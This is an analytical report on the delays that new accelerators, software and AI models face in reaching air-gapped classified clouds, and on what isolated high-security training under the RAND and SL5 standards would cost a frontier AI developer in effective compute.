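In 2023 an official of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, said he wanted to process data in AWS, analyse it with Microsoft's machine-learning tools and store the results in an Oracle database, but could not. He complained that the intelligence agencies had bought cloud services from five companies with no plan for how they would fit together, according to DefenseScoop's *Intelligence agencies confronting challenges with multi cloud environments* (2023). IBM had told him about a commercial exchange that links the providers' clouds.

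The complaint matters for lag because it weakens the main benefit of having several suppliers. An office whose data sits in AWS cannot easily use a newer tool that only Microsoft has brought to the high side. Customers could link the clouds themselves, but AWS's *Sample architectures* warns that running a cross-domain system is expensive, partly because of the staff it needs. AWS sells the alternative, so it has a commercial interest in giving this warning.

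Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, said at an AWS event in 2026 that the government could no longer accept procurement cycles of five to seven years and that everything in the cloud "basically keeps pace with industry", according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. Even the 1,120 days that the M6id took to reach the Secret region are shorter than such a cycle. Williams was hardly neutral, since his agency announced its first cloud authorised for secret nuclear data that day, with AWS as its partner.

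In response to complaints about missing services, Oracle claims that it brings every commercial service to its isolated regions and keeps them at technical parity. It has also told intelligence agencies that competitors offer stripped-down versions. Oracle has not published a dated list that would let outsiders check its claim. AWS has responded by extending a partner programme to its Secret and Top Secret clouds, to give outside software makers' products what it calls a "streamlined pathway" through compliance. The programme should shorten the paperwork for those products, but it will not bring AWS's own missing services any sooner.

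### Five explanations for the lag

Isolation is an obvious possible cause of delay, but it cannot explain on its own why one product took a month and another took three years. *Air-gapped ECK implementation*, from the search software company Elastic, reports that the lack of direct internet access slows deployment in many Pentagon organisations. The best evidence that isolation causes delay is the M6id, which reached the internet-connected GovCloud more than two years before the Secret region. However, GPT-5.2 crossed the same air gap in 35 days.

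Authorisation clearly takes time in some cases, including GPT-4 in the Top Secret cloud and, as Tucker reported, ChatGPT on an unclassified portal. It explains the delay for new servers much less well. AWS rents them out through EC2, which was already authorised, but the six ordinary server types took more than two years on average. Officials may also check new hardware, but those checks are unlikely to take longer for an Intel processor than for an H100.

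Weak demand would explain why ordinary servers came last, since few agencies would press for another type of Intel machine. This explanation also fits the economics of a small market, where fewer customers share the cost of bringing a product across. If that cost were 2 million dollars, to take an invented figure, each customer's share would be 200 dollars with 10,000 customers and 100,000 dollars with 20. AWS has tried to enlarge the market. Konkel (2026), in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*, reported that AWS was opening a Secret cloud to contractors and offering intelligence agencies up to 1 billion dollars in credits, although a company may also offer credits to take customers from a rival.

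Demand for AI, and for cloud computing in general, looks strong. In 2018 Sue Gordon, then the second-ranking American intelligence official, said "we can't keep people from putting data in the cloud", according to FedTech's *Intelligence Community Sees a Surge in Cloud Use* (2018). An official at the National Security Agency wants access to all AI models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Grider said that demand for the OpenAI model at Los Alamos was overwhelming from the start. Weak demand is therefore very unlikely to explain why Bedrock took more than two years to reach the Secret region.

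A chip shortage probably delayed the newest accelerators, since the B200 took months to reach even GovCloud, which is connected to the internet. But scarcity doesn't appear to be the main cause of lag in general, because the G6 and P5 AI servers arrived much sooner than ordinary servers, whose processors were much easier to buy.

The evidence for a shortage of cleared staff is the most indirect, because providers do not publish how many cleared engineers they have. AWS's 2025 notices for the Secret region suggest that a small team had many things to install. Four server types that share one Intel processor arrived one at a time, though a larger team could have installed them together. But AWS also opened a second Secret region that October and added Bedrock to the first a month later. Both would have been hard to do with a severe shortage of cleared engineers, unless those projects delayed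 the servers.

The most plausible account combines all five explanations. Isolation adds work to every product, and the supply of cleared staff limits how much of that work a provider can do each month. Customer demand then largely decides the order, which is why an H100 machine can arrive before an Intel server released a week later. Authorisation matters most for the first version of a service, and chip supply matters most for the newest accelerators. The evidence for the staffing limit is the weakest, because it rests on the timing of a few notices.

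### Delays that any isolated site would share

An AI company that ran its own isolated site would avoid some of these delays, because it would be the only customer and could choose its own security rules. The table separates the delays that come with isolation from those that come with serving many government customers through a shared cloud.

| Source of delay | At any isolated site | In a shared government cloud |
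|---|---|---|
| Bundling, transferring and checking software | Yes, for every update | Yes, often in several regions |
| Fixing faults without outside developers | Yes, unless they work inside | Yes, and they need clearances |
| Waiting for other cloud services | Only for services the site uses | Yes, across a large catalogue |
| Official authorisation | No, though the company may run its own review | Yes |
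| Accredited building | No, though it needs a secure one | Yes |
| Chip supply | Yes, as at a connected site | Yes, and the provider chooses among its regions |
| Power and liquid cooling | Yes, as at a connected site | Yes, sometimes in older buildings |
| Replacing failed parts | Yes, if parts that hold data must stay | Yes |

Fixing faults could improve the most, since a private developer can put the engineers who write its training software inside the perimeter. They would read the error logs themselves, and their corrections would not have to cross the gap. They would still need to bring in outside code, which AI researchers use a great deal, often in versions only days old. They would also lose web search and online coding assistants at their desks, unless the company brought those tools inside.

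## Plans and expert studies for training AI in isolation

An air gap delays new chips, software and models, but a developer that wanted to train in isolation would first need an isolated site with enough chips. Between late 2025 and July 2026, several companies announced new capacity for classified AI work. Amazon committed to an amount of electrical power and a maximum sum of money, while others described services they hoped to offer if the government paid for them.

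The companies use "training" for very different jobs. Fine-tuning adapts a finished model and may need anything from one server to a few hundred accelerators. Frontier training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from scratch from enormous amounts of text and other data. A pretraining run can occupy tens of thousands of accelerators for months, and they are normally close together because they exchange results every few seconds. Running a finished model, or inference, is much easier to spread out, since one group of chips can answer a user without the others.

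### Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts

In late 2025 Amazon announced plans to invest up to 50 billion dollars in AI and supercomputing for American government customers. It plans to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across GovCloud and its Secret and Top Secret clouds, with construction due to start in 2026. Amazon listed SageMaker, Bedrock, Nvidia's chips and its own Trainium chips among the products it will offer. Trainium will probably reach the classified regions, although Amazon did not say which chips would go to which cloud.

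The $50 billion is an upper limit, and the announcement included no completion date. Amazon also did not say how it would divide the power among the three clouds, which matters to anyone hoping to train there. If a site used Nvidia's 120-kilowatt racks of 72 GPUs, and a quarter of its power went to cooling and other equipment, each megawatt would support about 450 GPUs, and the full 1.3 gigawatts about 585,000. The table applies that ratio to three hypothetical ways to divide the power among AWS's six government regions, four of which are isolated.

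| Invented division of the 1.3 gigawatts | Power per isolated region receiving a share | GPUs per isolated region receiving a share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all six regions | 217 megawatts | 97,500 |
| Half to GovCloud, the rest shared by the four isolated regions | 163 megawatts | 73,000 |
| Half to GovCloud, the rest in one isolated region | 650 megawatts | 292,500 |

These are upper limits, since part of the power will go to simulations and ordinary servers. Even so, 73,000 GPUs would be more than three times the largest H100 cluster that AWS advertised in 2023, and nearly 30 times the number in Los Alamos's Venado. If Amazon builds what it announced, the isolated regions could have enough accelerators for serious training. The release notices contain no sign that they have enough today.

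Commercial developers are building larger single sites. Mark Zuckerberg announced in July 2025 that Meta's Prometheus site would exceed one gigawatt and open in 2026, and that another site, Hyperion, could grow to five gigawatts. An isolated region with 217 megawatts would have about a fifth of Prometheus's power. Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold-out capacity as revenue more than doubles* (2026) put the property and equipment of CoreWeave, a company that rents GPUs to AI developers, at 46.7 billion dollars, mostly in GPUs. Amazon's maximum spending on all its government clouds is only slightly more than the value of what this one specialised provider already owns.

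### The smaller announcements of summer 2026

On 30 July 2026, CoreWeave (2026) announced a partnership with the defence contractor Leidos to offer CoreWeave's cloud in data centres accredited as Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), the secure spaces in which the American government allows work on its most sensitive intelligence. CoreWeave would supply the platform for training and running models, and Leidos would help with secure design and accreditation. The companies listed training among the "envisioned" features. They named no site, opening date or number of chips, and how much computing they install will depend on what agencies need and what Congress funds.

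The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026) argued that the classified AI cloud business is limited by clearance, not chips. That is doubtful, because CoreWeave's capacity had sold out, and a sold-out provider has to buy more accelerators or turn away a commercial customer to fill a classified data hall.

In June 2026 Palantir, a software company with many government contracts, introduced a system for customising Nvidia's open Nemotron models in air-gapped environments. Anyone can download the weights of these models. According to Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, agencies can train the models further on their own data and keep the resulting weights. Nvidia, which sells the chips on which agencies would run the models, called the results "frontier-quality" but gave no test scores.

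This is fine-tuning, since Nvidia has already done the pretraining elsewhere. It suits an isolated site well because it doesn't need a frontier-scale cluster, and staff can carry in a new open model as soon as they have checked the files. But when Nvidia releases a better Nemotron, the agency has to repeat its fine-tuning on the new model or stay with the old one, so its customised model may lag further behind than the standard model.

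Two other announcements on 30 June widened access to classified clouds but did not specify any new AI capacity. NNSA (2026) launched a cloud for Secret/Restricted Data, a category that covers nuclear weapons information, to connect its laboratories, plants and other sites. The agency will use it for digital engineering, simulation, data analysis and its first work under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to scientific discovery.

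According to MeriTalk, AWS Secret Cloud for Industry gives defence contractors their own separate part of the existing Secret regions, and Northrop Grumman was the first to use it. Amazon lists training models on sensitive operational data among its uses. AWS is offering up to 20 million dollars in credits over three years, shared among all qualifying organisations. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) puts the reported cost of training GPT-4 at 78 million dollars, so the credits would cover about a quarter of one 2023 training run of that size.

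### RAND's highest security level

Much of the later work on isolated training starts from the same RAND study, which defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by which attackers a developer could hold off. At SL5, a developer could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and held workshops at which experts debated one another's estimates. Its recommendations rest on informed judgement, and nobody timed a research team working under these rules.

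At SL5, RAND expects developers to train on a completely isolated network and to do some or all of their research there. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave the network each month, in any form. At that rate, a thief would need 20 months to remove a one-terabyte model. Split among 500 researchers, the limit allows each person 100 megabytes a month, which is plenty for code and notes but too little for large datasets or detailed logs.

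RAND's software rules could put an isolated developer well behind its competitors. From SL4 upwards, security staff must review every application before it runs on a device with sensitive access, unless an important business need justifies an exception. RAND judged that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so much other code. A developer would have to work hard to secure them or write its own replacements. At SL5, all its software would have to come from its own engineers or from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community. The developer might therefore use older but safer tools than its competitors, or spend time rebuilding software that others download for free.

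Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it, so an SL5 developer must still install critical security updates on production systems within seven days. A developer that relied on packaged releases like those of Google's air-gapped cloud, one of which contained a 25-day-old operating-system image, would miss that deadline. It would need a faster route for urgent fixes, and that route would attract attackers.

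Research would also slow down in smaller ways. Changes to the code people use to access the weights would have to wait at least 24 hours so that several reviewers have a chance to block them, and each further attempt at a fix would take at least another day. Staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network to diagnose a failure, even one that had stopped a critical system.

RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity the most. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the company cut the number of people with access to a few dozen or fewer, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. They were equally divided on limiting the rate at which data can leave. Some said it would hardly affect legitimate work, and others expected severe harm. The experts therefore disagreed on how much these measures would slow researchers,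 which is what a developer would most want to know.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. A later proposal by researchers who worked on the RAND study, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), recommended three steps for the government to reach SL5: a feasibility study, then small pilot sites for running models "but not pretraining", and finally government-owned facilities costing tens of billions of dollars and operated by public-private partnerships. The pilot sites could also protect a model whose developer discovered only after training it that it was dangerous or strategically important.

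The order of these steps suggests that the researchers consider pretraining the hardest work to isolate. They also argue that developing the security tools would not slow AI progress, because the tools would burden a developer only when it used them. But they think a company that invested heavily in security would put itself at a disadvantage against competitors that did not.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

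The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into rules developers could follow. In *Security* (2025), a conference talk that May, one of its two leaders described a group of about 40 people who wanted American laboratories to be able to adopt SL5 within three years. By March 2026 the group had a 100-person technical track that included security engineers from frontier laboratories, and its target was 2028 or 2029.

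*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft, written after nine months of workshops and research. Contributors include OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head, though contributing does not imply endorsement. Like RAND's study, the draft relies on practitioners' judgement.

The Task Force would put training, research and the developer's own use of its models on one air-gapped network. The network could use encrypted lines to connect several secure sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco. Researchers would work inside the perimeter, so they would avoid the delay of fixing faults from outside.

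The weights of the most capable models would sit in smaller "Weight Enclaves" inside this network. Only digitally signed code that had passed testing could run there, and programmers could not write and run code interactively. In the wider network, researchers could try out code that had not passed full human review, but only in a confined environment. This should keep early experiments fast, though it would slow debugging of the large training run.

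New software from outside would have to cross two boundaries before reaching a frontier model. It would wait in a staging area while automated tools screened it, and people would examine some or all of the suspicious items. The screening would cover training data, code, configuration files, images and anything else a model might take as input, because an attacker could hide instructions or corrupted examples in any of them. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current detection methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers, so screening would delay every import without guaranteeing protection.

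The draft also limits how a developer could use several sites, because each enclave must occupy a single facility and may not connect to other enclaves by network. Staff would have to carry large transfers on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues say this could make training across distant sites infeasible, and list the problem as an open question. One speculative solution is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, with sites exchanging results on physical media once a day. A site that updated its model every 10 seconds would make 8,640 updates between exchanges, during which the sites' copies of the model could diverge.

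AWS's two Top Secret regions are more than 1,000 miles apart, so under the Task Force's rules their chips could not work together on an ordinary pretraining run. The largest building in Amazon's capacity plan would then limit the size of a frontier training run, whatever the total capacity across all regions.

Hardware is the other main constraint. The Task Force wants accelerators that encrypt data passing between chips and shield their memory from the host computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, do not fully meet these requirements, because their memory isolation depends on the host's processor. A developer that followed the draft strictly could therefore be unable to use the newest chip, however early it was delivered. The required features take years to develop, so the draft advises developers to approach chip makers early in a chip's design.

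The Task Force wants a laboratory to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. This goal is untested and assumes that the buildings, hardware and vetted staff are ready in advance. In the closest historical case, Microsoft spent 18 months preparing a single isolated system to run GPT-4, though it started without any such plan and did not have to train a frontier model there.

The draft is mainly intended for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. Such a laboratory would earn more from what its models discovered internally than from selling access to them, so it would lose fewer customers by disconnecting from the internet. A laboratory that still depended on sales would have to move its models out to a public service. RAND suggested sealed devices that could run a model without releasing its weights, but knew of none that existed.

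### Government standards

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a first draft, Special Publication 800-239, about a year later, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). Drawing on experience with supercomputers, NIST analyses the gaps in current protection for the machines that train and run models. Neither the plan nor the draft measures how isolation affects research.

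In July 2026 NIST (2026) scheduled talks for the same workshop on the Task Force's SL5 rules, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework. An AWS speaker was to compare AI security with supercomputing security, in a talk with a title about whether AI can live in a "walled garden". The comparison is natural because laboratories such as Los Alamos already run very large machines on classified networks. But AI training software changes all the time, unlike simulation code, which may change little for years.

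*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy consulted 21 experts, found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. This could lengthen the lag, because each isolated developer would have to negotiate its own checks with chip makers and software suppliers. A common standard could let a supplier prepare a product once and sell it to every isolated site.

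Speed also makes it harder to respond to attacks. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, warns that ordinary monitoring methods may be infeasible because AI systems move data so fast, and that the cost of lost computing time makes it harder to decide when to stop and investigate. At an assumed 3 dollars per GPU-hour, stopping a cluster of 100,000 GPUs for one day would lose 7.2 million dollars of computing time. The paper covers AI data centres in general, but an isolated site would probably need longer to clear an alarm because outside specialists could not log in to help.

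### Whether classified lag predicts a developer's lag

These plans and studies do not establish how far the delays in classified regions apply to an AI developer. The pessimistic view is that any isolated site would face similar delays, while the optimistic view is that the delays come mainly from the way cloud providers serve a small market with many customers.

A pessimist would expect an SL5 developer to face everything that slows the isolated cloud regions, plus further checks. AWS has run isolated regions since 2014, with cleared staff, experienced engineers and customers who have asked for AI for years. It still took 386 days to bring the H100 to the Secret region and 786 to bring Bedrock there. A developer building its first isolated site would have less experience and no existing transfer system. Its rules might also be stricter, since Thiergart and colleagues intend their complete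 standard to build on IL6, the level the Secret regions already meet.

A frontier developer would also need to move far more across the air gap than an agency does. An agency can work productively for months with the same model and supporting software, while a training team continually adopts new code libraries, datasets and evaluation tools, each of which must be screened. Short model lags such as GPT-5.2's 35 days would therefore be a poor guide to the delays a developer would face, because a finished model can arrive in one well-prepared transfer but developing one requires thousands of small transfers.

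The best evidence that an isolated AI developer would face shorter delays is the uneven order in which products reached classified clouds. Unpopular products, such as the M6id server, seem to have waited behind others. A developer with one site and one purpose would have few products waiting. Los Alamos, the nearest example of such a site, was running OpenAI's models on its classified network 134 days after o3's release.

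Chip supply is also a reason for optimism. An air gap does not slow the physical delivery of chips, and much of the wait for new accelerators happens before a site's security matters, as GovCloud's long wait for the B200 suggests. A developer ordering a hundred thousand accelerators would be one of the chip maker's largest customers and could negotiate early delivery. It could also design its building around the power and cooling needs of the next generation.

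A private developer's advantage in staff clearance is less certain. If The Next Web is right that clearance limits classified AI more than chips do, a private developer gains by setting its own rules for staff. But the Task Force's draft allows only the most thoroughly vetted employees into secure areas unescorted, always in pairs, and requires escorts for everyone else, including a chip maker's technicians. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough without government help. A private developer might therefore also run short of people allowed to work in secure areas, particularly when thousands of accelerators need installing at once.

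The evidence supports the optimist on finished models and, more tentatively, on chip delivery. It supports the pessimist on software, because according to the studies, reviews would be long even at a dedicated site. New accelerators need matching software, so if the chips arrived on the first day of sale but the software took another 60 days to pass review, the developer would still lag by 60 days.

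Microsoft and Los Alamos both converted existing machines, so neither tested how fast new chips could arrive. Amazon's new buildings may be a better test, since they are large and designed for AI from the start. If they receive a new generation of accelerators within weeks of AWS's commercial region in Virginia, the optimist's case will be much stronger. A long delay would be harder to interpret, because AWS could be choosing to supply commercial customers who want the same chips first.

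## Calculating what the lag would cost a frontier training programme

A delay matters more when the delayed thing improves quickly. A year-old building is nearly as good as a new one, but a year-old training cluster may be less than half the size of the newest. If something improves by a factor of g each year and reaches an isolated site L years late, the site has 1/g^L of what it would otherwise have. If training methods became three times as efficient each year and arrived six months late, the site would have 1/3^0.5, or 58 per cent, of the efficiency available outside. The inverse, g^L, is the lag factor, which is 1.73 in this example. A lag factor of 1 means no loss.

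Cost factors multiply when they are independent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the same logic to growth in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the savings from better methods. It multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from better algorithms, then rounds the product of 11.25 down to 10.

The cost factors that follow are arithmetic on stated assumptions, since nobody has measured a frontier developer working in isolation.

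### Chips and clusters

Suppose that chip speed doubles every two years and that every new chip arrives 386 days late, as the H100 did in AWS's Secret region. The lag would then make the available chips slower by a factor of 2^(386/730), or 1.44, so the same number of chips would do about 69 per cent of the work. A two-year doubling time is slightly optimistic. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* puts the growth at 36 per cent a year, which lowers the factor to 1.38. For a developer with a fixed budget, performance per dollar matters more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts its growth at 49 per cent a year since 2023, which gives a factor of 1.52.

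Cluster performance grows faster than chip performance because companies also buy more chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected data on about 500 clusters from 2019 to 2025 and found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5 times a year, with the number of chips and the performance of each chip both growing about 1.6 times a year. If an isolated site always had the cluster that leading developers had 386 days earlier, its cost factor would be 2.6. That figure already includes the slower chips, so multiplying it by 1.44 would count them twice.

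Recent growth has been faster. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* suggest another year of roughly fourfold growth in their total capacity.

| What arrives 386 days late | Assumed growth per year | Cost factor (arithmetic) |
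|---|---|---|
| Chips, at Rahman's rate | 1.36 times | 1.38 |
| Chips, doubling every two years | 1.41 times | 1.44 |
| Chip performance per dollar, at Epoch AI's rate | 1.49 times | 1.52 |
| Leading clusters, at Pilz and colleagues' rate | 2.5 times | 2.6 |
| Largest single site, at Epoch AI's rate | 3.3 times | 3.5 |
| Leading developers' total capacity, at Epoch AI's rate | about 4 times | 4.3 |

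The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster still, by about 5 times a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Using that rate would overstate the effect of isolation, because part of the growth comes from longer runs, and an isolated developer can run its machines for longer too. Pilz and colleagues cite an increase in run duration of 1.4 times a year.

### Training methods

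*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, which researchers usually round to a threefold gain each year. At the rounded rate, a developer that gets new methods 30 days late needs 9% more compute to reach the same performance, and one that gets them 90 days late needs 31% more. A developer could make up for the 30-day delay by extending a 90-day training run by eight or nine days.

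The threefold rate is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale and gives a central estimate of 6 times a year, with a range from 1 to 50. It first estimates how much capability a model gains from more training compute alone, then attributes the rest of the improvement to better methods. The first step uses only three families of Llama models, with four models in each. The first two families implied gains of about 5 and 4 times a year, and the third implied 20. The less capability compute adds, the more of the progress is attributed to better methods, so a small change in the first estimate changes the final one a lot.

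Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 times a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. MIRI measured how quickly developers could match an existing model with less compute, which is easier than building a better one, so its figure is a poor guide to what a frontier developer would lose.

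| Assumed gain per year | Basis | 30-day delay | 90-day delay | 180-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| 3 times | *Algorithmic progress in language models*, rounded | 1.09 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1.16 | 1.56 | 2.42 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.21 | 1.76 | 3.11 |
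| 50 times | Epoch AI, top of the interval | 1.38 | 2.62 | 6.88 |

The cost factors in the table are calculated from the assumed gains. The choice of estimate makes only a modest difference with a 30-day delay, but with a 180-day delay it determines whether the developer loses less than a third of its effective compute or more than five-sixths. Fast imports therefore reduce both the loss and the uncertainty about its size.

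Suppose the cluster is 386 days behind and methods are 30 days behind, while hardware compute grows 2.5 times a year and methods improve 3 times a year. The combined cost factor is 2.6 times 1.09, or about 2.9. Effective compute outside the classified region grows 7.5 times a year, so it takes about 192 days to grow by a factor of 2.9. The developer would therefore be a little over six months behind overall, although its hardware was more than a year late. If methods improved 6 times a year instead, the cost factor would rise to about 3.1, but the overall lag would fall to about 150 days because more of the progress would come from methods, which have the shorter delay.

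### Why the two factors are not fully independent

Some methods help more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. A developer with a smaller cluster would gain less from such a method even if it had access on the first day, so multiplying the two factors would understate its loss.

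The same finding also suggests that the formula can overstate the cost of getting methods late. Much of the measured progress may come from running a few known methods at larger scale, and an isolated developer already has those methods. Epoch AI's essay estimates the gain from the methods in that experiment at 2.23 times a year, which gives a cost factor of 1.22 for a 90-day delay. But the experiments were small, and the writer warns that the figure extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude of compute.

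Only methods from outside have to cross the gap. If half of a developer's progress (measured on a logarithmic scale) comes from its own researchers, a 90-day delay has a cost factor of 1.15 instead of 1.31 when progress is 3 times a year. Isolation also does not delay the many of competitors' best methods that are kept secret, since outsiders could not have read about them anyway. Data may be a bigger problem, because Epoch AI's essay attributes much of the progress to better training data, and a developer that buys data from outside would have to screen all of it.

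### Old chips, fixed schedules and spare power

The chip calculation assumes that competitors have the newest chips on the first day, but most of the commercial fleet is older. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, the H100 did not account for half of total performance until July 2024, about a year after AWS began renting it out and weeks before it reached the Secret region. The dataset covers an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of global capacity, so the date is approximate. Compared with the average commercial customer, the Secret region was hardly late. But the leading developers adopt new chips sooner, and performance per chip in their clusters grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. At that rate, the cost factor for chips alone is 1.64.

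Chips also improve in steps. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. AWS advertises its B200 machines as up to twice as fast as its earlier H200 machines. If a chip twice as fast came out every 730 days and reached the isolated site 386 days late, the site would match its competitors' speed for 344 days of each cycle and run at half their speed for the other 386. The factor of 1.44 is an average of those two periods. A developer that could schedule a major training run within the 344 days would not be slowed by the lag.

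A training run also fixes its hardware, and much of its software, for months. Suppose a developer starts a new run every 180 days and each method arrives 30 days late. Five times out of six, the method still arrives in time for the run in which a connected developer would have used it. The sixth time, it has to wait 180 days for the next run, so the delay still averages 30 days but comes as an occasional long wait. The developer knows when its runs will start, so it can reduce the risk by reviewing the most important imports first.

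A site can make up for slower chips by using more of them, if it has enough power. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of whole systems improves by 34 per cent a year, while Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* gives a faster rate. At those rates, a site with chips 386 days older would need 36 to 43 per cent more power to do the same work. A 217-megawatt region, an equal share of Amazon's planned government capacity, would do the work of about 152 to 159 megawatts of current chips if it used the older ones. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so a developer would have to plan for the extra power before it knew how late its chips would be.

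Raw speed is also an incomplete measure. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while capacity for running AI agents, a measure that takes account of memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6 times. Late chips may therefore set back research that mostly runs models, such as reinforcement learning, more than the formula suggests.

### Clusters that are small as well as late

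The cluster calculation assumes that the whole cluster arrives 386 days late, but that was the lag for only the first H100 machines. Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, 15 times the size of a hypothetical isolated site with 100,000. Colossus 1, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, set the size record with 100,000 H100s in September 2024, so in November 2026 the isolated site would have been 26 months behind the largest one. If its methods were fully up to date and outside methods improved threefold a year, it would still have been about 14 months behind in effective compute.

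A smaller cluster can sometimes still handle a frontier training run. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest industrial clusters had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, leaving the rest for experiments and other work. A site 2.6 times smaller than the leader could still fit the largest run, but with much less room for experiments. A site 15 times smaller would take about one and a half times as long to complete the run and would have no capacity left for anything else.

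The formula also assumes that the isolated site grows as fast as its competitors. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading company-owned systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year and the leading public-sector systems by 1.9. If a government-funded isolated site grew at the public-sector rate, the gap would widen by a factor of 1.4 each year, or 2.9 over three years, in addition to any initial gap.

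### Slower researchers

Slower research would put a developer further behind every year, whereas late deliveries cause a fixed delay. To illustrate this with invented percentages, if losing web search, outside help and online coding assistants slowed a developer's progress in methods by 10 per cent, it would be about 37 days behind after one year and 110 days behind after three. With methods improving threefold each year, the cost factor after three years would be 1.39, more than for a single 90-day delay. A 25 per cent slowdown would put the developer 274 days behind after three years, with a cost factor of 2.3.

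Whether the gap would keep growing depends on how hard new ideas are to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a loop in which better AI increases research output while each further advance takes more effort. If the rising effort outweighs the gains from better AI, a slower developer has easier discoveries left to make, and its gap in technology levels off. If the loop is strong enough to accelerate without more staff or chips, a small early disadvantage compounds. Such acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. The model leaves out the need for compute in training and experiments, which could prevent the acceleration.

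A frontier developer can replace some of the missing tools by running its own models inside the perimeter, which an agency waiting for a supplier's model cannot do. It could also measure how much it depends on the internet. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to heads of security, recommends recording which websites staff use, with their consent, before moving to an isolated network. The developer could then copy the most important sites inside and roughly estimate what it would lose without the rest.

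### Models trained inside the perimeter

The short model lags in classified clouds, such as the 35 days for GPT-5.2, matter much less to a developer that trains its own models. Its newest model is available inside the perimeter from the first day, and customers outside have to wait for it, so the delay is commercial. If effective compute grew 10 times a year and getting a model out took 60 days, a rival's model finished and released on the day the developer's model reached customers could have been trained with 1.46 times as much effective compute. The developer's researchers would have used their model throughout those 60 days, but they would have waited longer to learn from customers' use.

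The limit on outgoing data at RAND's highest security level would make transferring a large model out take more than a year, so a release would need a separate route. The developer would have to approve an exception, and the released copy would no longer have the same protection.

Outside evaluation raises a similar problem. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues allows protected information to be stored or processed only in "Red Zones", and it cannot be reached over a network from outside them. An independent evaluator would have to work inside a Red Zone, using only testing tools that had passed the import checks, or wait for the developer to move a copy of the model out. If a law or a customer required such tests before the developer could use a new model internally, the delay would affect research too.

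### When isolation costs weeks and when it costs a year

Isolation could delay a developer by only a few weeks if several conditions all held. The developer would need a cluster about as large as its competitors', which means securing land and power around two years ahead. The chip maker would have to deliver new accelerators to the developer as early as to other large customers, and security staff would have to clear most outside software and data within about a month. Researchers would have to work inside the perimeter with strong AI tools of their own. If hardware and methods both arrived 30 days late and research was no slower, the cost factor would be 1.18 at the growth rates of 2.5 and 3 times a year.

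Losing a full year would take a much larger hardware shortfall or a lasting slowdown in research. At the same growth rates, a developer a year behind has 7.5 times less effective compute. With methods 90 days late, it would be that far behind if its cluster were about 5.7 times smaller than the leading one, the size the leaders had 23 months earlier. A developer could easily be in that position if it rented space in a government region built for running finished models. It could also lose a year of progress in methods without a chip shortage if isolation slowed its research by a quarter for four years.
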